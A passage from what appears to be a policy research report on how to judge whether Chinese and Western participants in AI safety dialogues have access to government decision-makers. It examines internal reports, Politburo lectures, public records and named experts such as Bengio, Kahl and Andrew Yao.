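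The best evidence comes from people who were involved. The 2021 rules include a clause protecting workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms, which had little to do with the CAC's usual concerns. Advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that the clause came from public anger over a 2020 magazine article about food-delivery riders. The article drew on years of research by sociologists such as Sun Ping. Sun may therefore have influenced a national regulation without any access to the officials who wrote it.

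## Finding signs that advice reaches Chinese leaders

A scholar who never joins a drafting group can still send advice to the people above the drafters. In China, much of this advice goes into internal reports (*neican*), which party offices collect, shorten and pass to leaders. Outsiders cannot read these reports. They can see occasional contact between experts and leaders, such as a lecture or a published letter, but can easily read too much into it.

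### How an internal report reaches a leader

Zhao's *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (2022) describes the system from interviews with nine scholars, three university administrators and six party officials who compile reports. Zhao found them through personal contacts, so they may not be typical.

A report is usually at most about 6,000 words long. It describes a problem, proposes a solution and names who should act, without the theory or literature review of an academic paper. Authors usually give it to a body with the right to submit reports, such as a local party office or the state news agency, Xinhua. These bodies send material every day to the General Office of the party's Central Committee, which set up the present system in 1985. The General Office also has "direct reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools, so that reports can bypass superiors who might suppress them.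 There were more than 200 of these points in 2017 (Tsai 2026, *Reshaping the State*).

Officials discard much of the material they receive. Tsai gives the example of Guangxi, a region of some 50 million people, whose party office could normally send Beijing only two items a day. Staff in Beijing then select, edit and combine items into classified journals for the leaders. By this point, an author's argument may be much shorter or combined with other people's work.

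A leader who wants something done writes a comment (*pishi*) on the report. China Media Project's *Written Comments* explains that a comment can convey the leader's attitude, approve a course of action or name the officials who should handle the matter, which then gets priority. The wording makes a big difference. One scholar told Zhao about two reports that had received comments. One comment named a person and a department to deal with the problem, and an investigation soon followed. The other asked the relevant departments to "study" the report, and little happened.

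Comments from the very top are rare. One official told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the "core leader", meaning Xi, comments on a few hundred, which is roughly one in a hundred.

Some letters skip the selection. According to Tsai, letters from retired officials and a leader's old acquaintances go through the General Office's Secretarial Bureau, whose staff are not allowed to open them. Xi reportedly still gets letters this way from a farmer he met when he worked in Zhejiang province. A professor with this kind of access might never need to write an internal report.

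### The opening to academics and companies

Before Xi took office in 2012, people outside the party and government could rarely use the reporting system. One scholar told Zhao that a ministry asked in 2013 for a 3,000-word version of a book. The scholar was busy and didn't realise that the officials wanted an internal report, so told them to write it themselves. Politburo members have since commented several times on the scholar's reports.

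Leaders turned to outsiders because their own sources were unreliable. Local governments kept bad news from Beijing, and the ministries' research institutes tended to favour their ministries. The party first gave reporting channels to selected think tanks, 25 of which now report directly to the General Office. Individual academics and researchers at large private companies gained channels later, largely because local party committees were competing with each other. The General Office ranks the committees by the reports they contribute, and a low rank can damage a local leader's career.

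Local officials therefore began to look for authors. Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, told every city department to submit at least 20 items a month and gave 30 points for each one that received a comment from a central leader. Shenzhen lets anyone submit a report. In 2018 its party office forwarded a private think tank's report, which received a comment from Xi and helped shape the development plan for the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong.

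Writing internal reports is therefore not unusual today for a Chinese dialogue participant. Several offices may be competing for a well-known professor's work, and a company researcher in Shenzhen also has a channel for submitting reports. How far the reports get is more informative than whether a participant writes them.

### Why self-reported success is inflated

Zhao's figures come from a national database to which universities report their humanities and social science output. Universities submitted 8,166 advisory reports in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019, and government and party bodies accepted an average of 48.5 percent. *Does academic opinion matter?*, by Zhao and Ke Xiao in Melbourne Asia Review, extends the count to 2021, when universities submitted 44,874 reports and officials accepted 21,967.

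About half of the reports were accepted, but this figure counts acceptance by a city office the same as acceptance in Beijing. A report can also be accepted without any leader commenting on it. The figures are weak evidence about AI scientists, whose reports may not appear in a database for the humanities and social sciences.

Many universities pay researchers who receive comments from leaders, because higher officials count these comments when they assess university leaders' performance. Some institutions offer up to 100,000 yuan for a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, which was about a year's average academic salary in 2018. In staff appraisals, such a comment can count as much as an article in a top international social science journal. Since 2014, a comment from a leader of ministerial rank or above has also allowed scholars to skip the usual evaluation of projects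 with national social science funding. *Motivated to Be Policy Entrepreneurs* (Ye and Xue, 2025) found that money, career prospects and reputation all encourage researchers to write internal reports and to get better at it.

None of these rewards depends on whether the comment changed a policy. Experts have every reason to mention comments in biographies and grant applications, and hardly anyone lists the reports that received no answer. They often use a standard phrase such as 获中央领导批示 ("received written comments from central leaders"). The weaker word 采纳 ("accepted") may mean only that an office took the report. Readers can rarely check a claim that leaders commented, because the text of a comment is classified. The General Office does issue certificates of acceptance, so a university could confirm that a report was accepted.

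Published success stories have a similar problem. Wang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* includes a 1993 report on state capacity that Xinhua circulated internally. Six of its seven recommendations became policy. Wang wrote the report with the economist Hu Angang, so he knows the episode well but is not a neutral judge of it. Officials may also have already been considering some of the same measures.

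Another of Wang's cases is more convincing because the letter, the leader's comment and the action are all public and followed one another closely. In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to the party leadership to propose a national programme for advanced technology. Deng Xiaoping commented that the matter needed a swift decision. More than 200 experts then spent about six months planning what became the 863 Program, which funded Chinese high technology for decades.

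An AI expert who claims to have received a written comment from a leader should be able to say which leader wrote it, in what year and on what subject, even if the text is secret. These details matter because a biography could use the phrase "comments from leaders" for either a vice premier's comment on a report about model testing or a vice-governor's comment on a report about robots in nursing homes. Only the first would be excellent evidence of access on AI safety.

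### Lectures, symposiums and delegations

A lecture to the Politburo is one of the most impressive-looking signs of contact with Chinese leaders. The Politburo consists of 24 of the party's most senior people and holds a study session roughly every six weeks, usually with a lecture by an academic or think-tank expert. According to an anonymous author in ChinaTalk, party officials choose the expert and work with them on the text. One professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three rehearsals. The author argues that the sessions usually serve to settle and spread the leader's views, and seldom to introduce new policy.

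An invitation to lecture China's leaders shows that party officials trust the lecturer and regard them as an authority. It gives the lecturer a rare chance to speak to the whole leadership at once. But officials know beforehand what the lecturer will say, and have probably asked for changes, so the lecture is weak evidence that the leaders heard a new idea. The months of preparation may benefit the lecturer more than the lecture itself, if they lead to lasting contact with the officials involved.

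Xue Lan, the State Council counsellor, has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, according to ChinaTalk. The latest, on 29 November 2019, covered emergency management, the Tsinghua SDG Institute reported. Three invitations suggest a lasting reputation with the officials who organise the sessions, and they strengthen the case that Xue is a trusted general adviser. They are weaker evidence that Xue advises leaders on AI, because other people lectured at the only two sessions the Politburo has held on that subject.

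A leader's symposium is a less exclusive event, where a premier or president hears from a group of scholars or business people. Singer and colleagues note that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. The meeting with Li was a symposium on the draft government work report, like the one Xue attended in 2014. Liang's invitations show that China's leaders had noticed DeepSeek and wanted the public to know it, but not that anyone asked for his views on safety. A single symposium has many guests and limited time, so each guest has little chance to persuade anyone. Repeated invitations are more informative, and Wang cites them as evidence of Hu Angang's standing.

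Travel in an official delegation is the only one of these signs that directly concerns mandate, because the government has chosen the person to go on its behalf. That mandate may cover only one trip and allow little freedom. At the British AI summit in 2023, the vice minister Wu Zhaohui gave China's public position in a speech, which the science ministry put on its website, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. A professor in the delegation might have helped with the speech or only attended. The British hosts also invited Chinese companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A participant who "attended the summit with China" may therefore not have been in the delegation, so an organiser should ask who invited them.

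### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who helped found IDAIS, taught in the United States for many years before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. He is dean of its College of AI and of an institute whose undergraduate programme has produced founders of leading Chinese AI companies. He is also the most consistent Chinese supporter of the IDAIS statements. He signed those from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an online list of participants, and later those from Shanghai and London. According to Tsinghua University, the 2026 London statement warned that small groups would soon be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now.

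On 11 June 2024 Xi wrote Yao a letter, which state media published. Foreign writers on Chinese AI safety often mention it, but the full Chinese text does not contain the words for "artificial intelligence" or "safety". Xi praises Yao's twenty years of teaching and research in China. He asks Yao to keep looking for ways for China to train its own innovative scientists, to encourage work across disciplines and "frontier innovation", and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology. "Frontier" here means new research in general, though readers used to the phrase "frontier AI safety" could misunderstand it.

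Xi was also replying to a letter from Yao. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Yao described his teaching and research in the letter and promised to contribute to China's national rejuvenation. Xinhua only summarises the letter, so Yao might also have mentioned the dangers of AI, but nothing in Xi's reply responds to such a mention.

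The letter is still somewhat relevant to AI safety. Yao had already signed two IDAIS statements when Xi praised him, so his warnings had evidently not made him unacceptable. Three weeks later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". A scientist whom Xi has publicly praised can probably say such things more safely than a younger colleague. This protection matters for a dialogue, but it does not mean he can get a message to Xi.

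A meeting in July 2025 is better evidence of access. Before that year's conference, Yao met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Geoffrey Hinton and two former American technology executives. *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter on the conference, quotes Chen as saying that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety". Chen was president of Tsinghua from 2012 to 2015, when Yao ran an institute there, so they very likely knew each other already. If they have stayed in touch, Yao has a personal route to a very senior politician. But the official account doesn't mention which AI risks the group discussed, and Chen may have been more interested in meeting Hinton, who had recently won a Nobel Prize.

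Yao has great prestige and political protection, and probably some access to at least one Politburo member. There is no public sign that he advises the officials who write China's AI rules.

### The Politburo's two sessions on AI

The Politburo held its second session on AI on 25 April 2025. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary, confirms that the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first session, in October 2018, and DigiChina translated that summary. Neither summary gives the content of the lecture, and both mostly report Xi's own speech.

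| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen | Zheng Nanning |
| Subject | Current state and trends of AI | Development and supervision of AI |
| Xi on risk | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Proposed response | Laws, ethics, and research on social and legal issues | Laws and ethics, plus systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
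| Stated aim | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | The same |
| Other countries | Mainly as competitors | Competition, but also cooperation, aid to developing countries and global rules |

Xi spoke more strongly about risk in 2025 and proposed more specific measures, but most of the speech was still about chips, basic research, data and the use of AI in industry.

Zheng is an expert in computer vision, a former president of his university, and a former chief scientist for information technology in the 863 Program. A ChinaTalk writer notes that both lecturers have spoken about AI risks, and suggests that Xi's chosen experts resemble worried scientists like Yoshua Bengio and Hinton more than sceptics. The dates weaken this argument. Gao's paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture. Zheng had called AI a double-edged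 sword before, but according to Concordia AI he had not spoken publicly about the risks of the most advanced systems until July 2025, three months after his lecture. In a speech that month, he warned that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond human control. Party officials may have chosen both men simply because they were eminent engineers with long records of service to the state.

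Zheng and Gao have both spoken at events alongside people from the dialogues. Gao spoke at Concordia AI's safety forum in July 2024, as did Bengio and Zeng Yi, and Zheng spoke at the 2025 World AI Conference, as did Bengio and Hinton. These were large public events, and each took place after that speaker's lecture to the leadership. Neither man is among the IDAIS signatories whom Concordia AI names for Shanghai or Tsinghua names for London, but both sources name only some of the signatories, so an organiser should check the full lists. If neither has joined a dialogue, both people known to have briefed China's leadership on AI came from outside the group that foreigners usually meet.

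### Did CnAISDA's members influence Xi's words?

Singer and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that Xi's speech might be a sign of influence by "the CnAISDA group", meaning the experts behind the network. They wrote that the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking, but that its ability to change policy within China was still an open question.

The best argument for their suggestion is a similarity in wording. At its launch in Paris, ten weeks before the session, CnAISDA circulated a document that called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. ChinaTalk's author thought that Xi's call for early warning was closer to this wording than to previous policy statements. The similarity is weaker in Chinese. The Chinese version of the document has no word for "thresholds" and calls only for early warning (预警), an everyday term in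 Chinese disaster planning.

Xi had used very similar language before CnAISDA existed. At the 2019 session on emergency management, he called for better risk assessment, "monitoring and early warning", and emergency plans, according to China Daily's bilingual summary. Xue Lan lectured at that session and later joined CnAISDA's leadership, but probably did not supply the vocabulary, since China's emergency response law of 2007 already had a chapter on monitoring and early warning.

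Earlier party and government decisions also pointed the same way. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry's October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for technologies "to prevent AI risks". The party's July 2024 decision on AI safety supervision listed the subject with public safety issues such as pandemics. An official turning that decision into a speech for Xi could easily have used the standard language of emergency planning.

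Some of the borrowing probably went the other way. The Paris document calls for AI that is "safe, controllable, and reliable", almost exactly the aim Xi had set in 2018. Chinese experts who want official support have good reason to use the party's phrases, so any later similarity is hard to interpret.

Another phrase in Xi's speech resembles one of Xue's but has a different meaning. Xi called AI a potential "international public good", and Xue had led a report that described AI safety as a "global public good". As ChinaTalk points out, Xi was talking about sharing the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries, while Xue's report was about protecting everyone from its dangers.

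DeepSeek's success is a simpler explanation for the timing. It gave China's leaders an urgent reason to study AI, and it meant a serious accident could now start in a Chinese laboratory. If officials began preparing the session in January, they started before CnAISDA launched in February. The launch itself is unlikely to have prompted Xi's words, though advice from CnAISDA's members, who had been making their case since the previous summer, could still have done so.

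The CnAISDA experts may well have helped make AI risk a respectable subject in Beijing, but Xi's speech adds little evidence that they did, because everything he said about risk has a plausible source elsewhere in Chinese policy. The Paris document also called for scientific agreement on "red lines" and warned of existential risk. The official summary of the speech uses neither term, and either would have been much harder to explain without the group's influence.

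## Judging where Western participants sit

Much of the evidence on Chinese participants is indirect because the advice that reaches Chinese leaders is secret. Western governments publish more about whom they meet and who advises them, and an organiser can check much of this in an afternoon. But the records cover some kinds of contact much better than others, and the White House no longer publishes the record that used to be the most useful.

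### What Western governments publish

| Record | What it can show | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US federal advisory committee database | Members, terms and meetings of committees that advise agencies | Most subcommittees; officials who consult someone informally |
| White House visitor logs | Who came, when, and whom they saw | Nothing for Trump's second term; no phone calls or meetings elsewhere |
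| Testimony to legislatures | A committee wanted this person's evidence | Almost nothing about contact with ministers or the White House |
| UK lists of ministers' meetings | The outside organisation, the date and a short subject | Vague subjects, months of delay, few officials below the top |
| Lobbying registers | Who pays for lobbying, on what subjects | Unpaid academics; in many countries, the officials' names |

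Advisory committee rosters are the closest American equivalent to a Chinese ministry's list of expert committee members. A 1972 law requires US agencies to give these committees a charter and report their members and meetings to a public database. An organiser can therefore find, within a few minutes, the kind of date that remains uncertain for Xue Lan's counsellorship. The database does not record officials' phone calls to professors, though much of the best advice may be given that way.

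White House visitor logs used to fill part of that gap. Barack Obama was the first president to release them, and Joe Biden released them every month, but Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025) reported in February that Trump would keep them closed, as he did in his first term. The Secret Service keeps the logs, and its records are open to freedom of information requests. But National Security Archive's *Biden Pledges Open White House Visitor Logs* (2021) describes how a memorandum between the White House and the Secret Service made the logs presidential records, which are exempt. Presidential records stay closed until five years after a president leaves office, so the current term's logs should open in January 2034.

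Even that date is in doubt. The Justice Department argues that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). A federal judge ruled against the administration this year. Three appeals judges pressed the government's lawyers hard at a hearing on 16 October (Hallas, 2026, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*). The Supreme Court may have to settle the case.

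The Biden logs are still worth searching, because they can confirm that someone visited the White House before 2025 and show whom the visitor saw. They are a weaker guide to how important a visitor was. Alex Soros, the son of a major Democratic donor, had about two dozen visits, and a scientist who came once might have spent an hour with the national security adviser.

For the present term, the official digest of the president's public schedule is a partial substitute. It can be surprisingly detailed, as when the White House (2026) recorded that Trump bought marble at a tile shop in Lake Worth, Florida, on 2 January. But the digest covers only what the press office chooses to announce, and a scientist who briefed White House staff would not appear in it.

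Freedom of information requests have also revealed less than requesters hoped about how the White House handles advanced AI. In September, Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court over the framework that officials could use to review new models. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any dialogue participant helped design the framework.

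Testimony is much easier to find, since the US Congress publishes its witnesses' statements. Nongovernmental witnesses before the House of Representatives must also disclose recent federal grants and foreign government money related to the subject, which can reveal ties that their biographies leave out. In Britain, anyone can send written evidence to a parliamentary committee, which usually publishes it. An invitation to give evidence in person means more, though one clerk may simply have been looking for a good speaker.

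British departments publish their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter. An entry such as "to discuss AI safety" beside a university's name is good evidence that somebody from the university met the minister. It doesn't show which professor came, or whether 30 other people were in the room. Special advisers often decide what a minister reads, but departments do not normally publish the advisers' meetings with outside experts.

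Lobbying registers mostly help with company staff. American companies report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, what subjects they lobbied on, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, but not which officials. The British register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a company's own policy team doesn't have to register. Canada's is better because its monthly reports name the senior official and give the date of each conversation. None of them would normally include a professor who gives unpaid advice.

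These records can confirm a claim of access, but they can't reliably refute one. A participant who says they met the British technology secretary last spring may have done so at a conference dinner, even if the published list shows no such meeting.

### The kinds of participant

| Kind | Example | Main source of access | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with an intergovernmental role | Yoshua Bengio | Governments that sponsor the work | The role ends, or a government withdraws |
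| Scientist without such a role | Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Reputation, testimony, the press | Politicians lose interest |
| Former official | Colin Kahl | Old colleagues still in office | The other party wins |
| Company staff | Sam Bowman of Anthropic | The employer's own access | A new job, or a quarrel between company and government |
| Serving official | Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator | The office | A transfer |

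Ong signed the IDAIS statement in Venice in 2024 while she was an assistant chief executive at the regulator. Serving officials are more common at Track 1.5 meetings, but the label can hide an imbalance between the two sides. At a dialogue in Beijing on 12 November 2026, which covered relations in general rather than AI, the head of the Communist Party's International Department spoke and Chinese government departments sent people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes the Americans as representatives of political parties and of the strategic and business communities, and doesn't mention the executive branch. The American side of August's Track 1.5 dialogue looked similar, since the only American participant named in the press was the Asia Society. An American at such a meeting may hear directly from Chinese officials but have no American official to report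 to.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, a large AI research institute in the city. His most important role for access is chair of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. Britain commissioned the report after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel, and Zeng Yi held China's seat for the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

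The role helps Bengio most in London, where Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, provides the report's secretariat. His team therefore deals with British officials as part of its ordinary work. The career civil servants who ran this arrangement stayed when the ministers left, and it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024.

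Separately, the Canadian government made him chair of an advisory group on safe and secure AI in March 2025. An organiser who wants to rely on this connection should check when the group last met, as they would for any Chinese expert committee.

The report gives Bengio much less access in Washington. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second. The Trump administration has put faster development ahead of the precautions he recommends, so its officials have little political reason to consult him. He may still know career staff who commented on drafts, but those ties are weak and the staff currently have limited influence.

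The report also limits what its chair can pass on through official channels, because it summarises evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments. When Bengio signs an IDAIS statement calling for a ban on certain kinds of AI system, he does so as a private scientist, without a mandate from the countries behind the report. A Chinese colleague could easily misunderstand this, because Bengio may present the report to ministers one week and the proposed ban to other scientists the next.

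Bengio therefore has a strong position with the British government, some standing with the Canadian government and little with the American one. "Close to Western governments" accurately describes him only if the United States is excluded.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell

Hinton has won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award but holds no government post. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded a centre for research on AI that stays under human control, and he helped to start IDAIS. Bengio is Canadian, Hinton is British and Canadian, and Russell was born in Britain, though newspapers often present all three as voices in an American debate. It therefore helps to specify which state is meant when assessing how close each of them is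 to state decision-making.

Their fame gets them meetings that lesser-known experts could not get. In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income. This is useful evidence because he named the office and the advice. But it is his own account, the advice concerned jobs rather than the loss of control over AI, and the government lost an election two months later.

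Russell's best public record in Washington is a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, where a Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, were both interested in new laws. Their present terms run to 2029 and 2031, so ties formed at a hearing can last longer than ties to a White House. The hearing record ends with the written answers to follow-up questions, so evidence that Russell has kept up these ties would have to come from him or the senators' staff.

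The three witnesses, Amodei, Russell and Bengio, gave similar warnings about what AI systems might soon be able to do. Three years later, only Amodei sat at the president's table when the AI companies signed their accord. He had no better claim to be there as a scientist, but he ran a company whose products the government wanted and whose conduct it had to worry about.

Hinton and Russell can also affect decisions without access to the people who make them, by changing what voters and journalists worry about. A politician who hears about loss of control from constituents may do more than one who hears about it from a professor in private. But this kind of influence is hard to trace to one person, and it does not help an organiser who needs to get a message from Beijing to a particular official within days.

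### Colin Kahl and the Brookings talks

The American side of the talks between Brookings and CISS depends much more on former colleagues. Kahl was one of the most senior civilians in the Pentagon as under secretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023. The Carnegie podcast Pivotal States introduces him as director of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. In January 2025, when he introduced the project at a public Brookings event, he was also a scholar there.

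That event took place on 10 January, ten days before Trump's inauguration. Kahl could still have called former colleagues at the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Security Council then, and some of them could have put a point from the talks into a paper for the president. By the end of the month, Kahl had the same knowledge, title and contacts, but almost all the political appointees among those contacts had left their posts.

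Kahl kept some contacts. Officers and career officials stay through a change of president, and Democrats in Congress have reason to listen to a former Pentagon official. But career staff have less say over policy, and under an administration that distrusts its predecessor they may not want to be known for taking advice from a Biden appointee. Kahl is also clearly identified with the Democrats. The Senate confirmed him in 2021 by 49 votes to 45, with no Republican votes in favour.

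The project's other publicly visible members have similar backgrounds. Ryan Hass, who interviews R. David Edelman about the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue*, was Obama's China director at the National Security Council, and Edelman also worked in Obama's White House. The teams are large and may include Republicans among their less visible members. If they don't, a single election can cut most of the American side off from the White House.

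The talks themselves are less fragile. They began in Trump's first term and continued through Biden's presidency into Trump's second term. Their American members gain and lose access as the presidency changes hands, and a member who looks isolated in 2026 could be a senior official in 2029. Kahl, for example, served under Obama and Biden and worked at universities and think tanks in between. A Chinese participant may have good reason to maintain a long acquaintance with him even though he can convey little to the White House now.

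### The first weeks of a new administration

Former officials lose their contacts quickly because American presidents fill about 4,000 posts with their own people. Outside advisers can lose their positions too. On inauguration day, 20 January 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security immediately dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. In March the department announced that it was also ending committees that the law did not require. A computer scientist who had served on one of these committees and worked with another wrote in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the mass dismissal broke with how such committees had worked.

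The dismissals probably included the members of Biden's AI Safety and Security Board. Pandagle, in *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership*, lists the board among the affected bodies, although the article misidentifies who ordered the dismissals. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had all sat on the board. Twenty months later, each of these companies had someone at Trump's table, so losing the seat did them very little harm. The board's academics and civil rights advocates had no company to help them regain access.

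Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who signed the first IDAIS statement, near Oxford, held a firmer position than any committee member. He sat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that Congress created after the September 11 attacks. Trump nominated him in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, and he served throughout Biden's presidency. On 21 January 2025 he received an email asking him to resign within two days. He did not, and the White House dismissed him.

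Felten sued, and in May a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law, as JURIST reported in *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The ruling gave Felten little access to state decision-making, because his term had expired on 29 January 2025 and he could stay for at most a year after that, according to the order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). A participant list from October 2023 would show an American with a government appointment at the first IDAIS meeting. An organiser who relied on that list in February 2025 would have been wrong, and even Felten's lawyers could not have been certain whether he held the post.

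Fu Ying's ties have weakened much more slowly, as old colleagues retire. No rival party took power when she left the Foreign Ministry in 2013, and younger colleagues she had supervised kept rising there. Thirteen years later she may still know people in the right department, whereas Kahl lost most of his political contacts in the executive branch eighteen months after he left the Pentagon.

Chinese ties can also break suddenly, for different reasons. Liu Haixing, the official who spoke at November's Beijing dialogue, has run the party's International Department only since autumn 2025. His predecessor, Liu Jianchao, was well known to foreign scholars, and many expected him to become foreign minister. He disappeared from public view at the end of July 2025, and newspapers reported in August that investigators had detained him. Contacts who had relied on him lost that channel without the advance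 notice that a scheduled US election or inauguration provides.

The members of the digital economy dialogue, which met in Beijing in October 2025, evidently had this problem in mind. In the agreement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, they asked for contact points that "survive political transitions and bureaucratic change in both countries" and for formal links between unofficial and official meetings. The American side could include people from both parties in every delegation, so that at least some of them know the current officials.

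### Who reaches the White House in late 2026

The federal task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, shows whose advice the president wants. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists its members more fully than the first reports did, and includes the defense secretary. Its two advisers from outside government are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March, and Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush.

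Like Kahl, Rice has run an institute at Stanford (she became director of the Hoover Institution in 2020) and held high office in foreign and security policy. She left government in January 2009, more than fourteen years before Kahl did, so her contacts would be more out of date if only time mattered. But she is a Republican, and she advises the task force.

Company heads have the most visible access of anyone outside government. On 29 September Trump gathered them for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the executives at the meeting included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai,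 Jensen Huang and Amodei. Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference that day. OpenAI signed without Altman there, so its access belongs to the company more than to any one person.

Access to decision-makers does not guarantee influence over them. Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced models, and Basu calls him a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. He signed the accord and told reporters that it was only a start. In a television interview published the next day, Clayton rejected the idea of a coordinated slowdown, saying "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy". Amodei can evidently get his views to decision-makers, but they disagree with him about a slowdown.

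None of these people appears to attend the main AI dialogues. The published signatories of the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice include no member of the task force and no head of a company that signed the accord. Nor did the eight Americans who went to Beijing for the digital economy dialogue in October 2025. Their leader, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, held Clayton's present job, director of national intelligence, under Obama, but he left in 2010, so his having held it does not show a direct line to the task force. Evidence on the Brookings talks is less complete because only a few participants speak about them in public.

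Western companies send staff to these dialogues. Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice statement in 2024. The participant list of SCAI (2025), an AI conference that Singapore hosted that April, includes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, along with researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese companies have sometimes sent more senior people, such as the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing.

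Staff like Bowman and Heidecke may offer the shortest route from a dialogue to the White House, but a message could be dropped at several points along the way. Suppose Chinese scientists tell Bowman that they would support a shared test for AI systems that deceive their developers. Bowman has to think it worth raising with Amodei, Amodei has to use part of a short meeting with officials to pass it on, and the officials have to be willing to take an idea about China from Anthropic. The route would probably work better for something the company could do on its own, such as running the test, because Amodei could make that decision himself.

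Think-tank experts on China are another possible route, and their public remarks give some idea of how close they are to the official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings discussion on 6 October, Matt Sheehan and the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said they hoped the two governments' next round, due in November, would lead to a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. They sounded like well-informed outsiders, but an expert whom the Treasury had consulted in confidence might have spoken the same way, so the remarks are only slight evidence that neither of them took part in the preparations.

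Dialogue participants have a small opening to reach the task force. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, companies that run critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to ABC News. The list does not mention scientists or universities, though a dialogue participant could still submit views through a public interest group. Clayton has promised a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. If the report lists whom the task force consulted, it will be the best public evidence yet of which outside experts have access to the officials in charge of AI.

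## How reliable outsiders' judgments have been

Public records can confirm parts of a participant's story, but someone still has to judge from them how close the participant is to state decision-making, usually by asking others who know the field. Social scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether this works. A few cases give some idea of how well outsiders judged, because the facts came out later, through official announcements or after the Soviet Union collapsed.

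### Post, reputation and decisions

The argument began with American cities. The easiest way to find out who runs a city is to list the people with important posts, such as the mayor and the heads of the largest banks. Anyone can check such a list, but it leaves out influential people without a post, like the invented Professor Shen, and includes office-holders nobody consults, like Mr Zhao.

Floyd Hunter made a second method famous with a 1953 study of Atlanta. Rice's *Who Rules in Local Communities* (1982) describes how Hunter asked newspaper editors and the managers of civic groups, such as the chamber of commerce, for lists of the city's leaders. A panel of judges then picked the top names. The method assumes that well-placed people know who runs their city. Hunter concluded that a small elite ran Atlanta.

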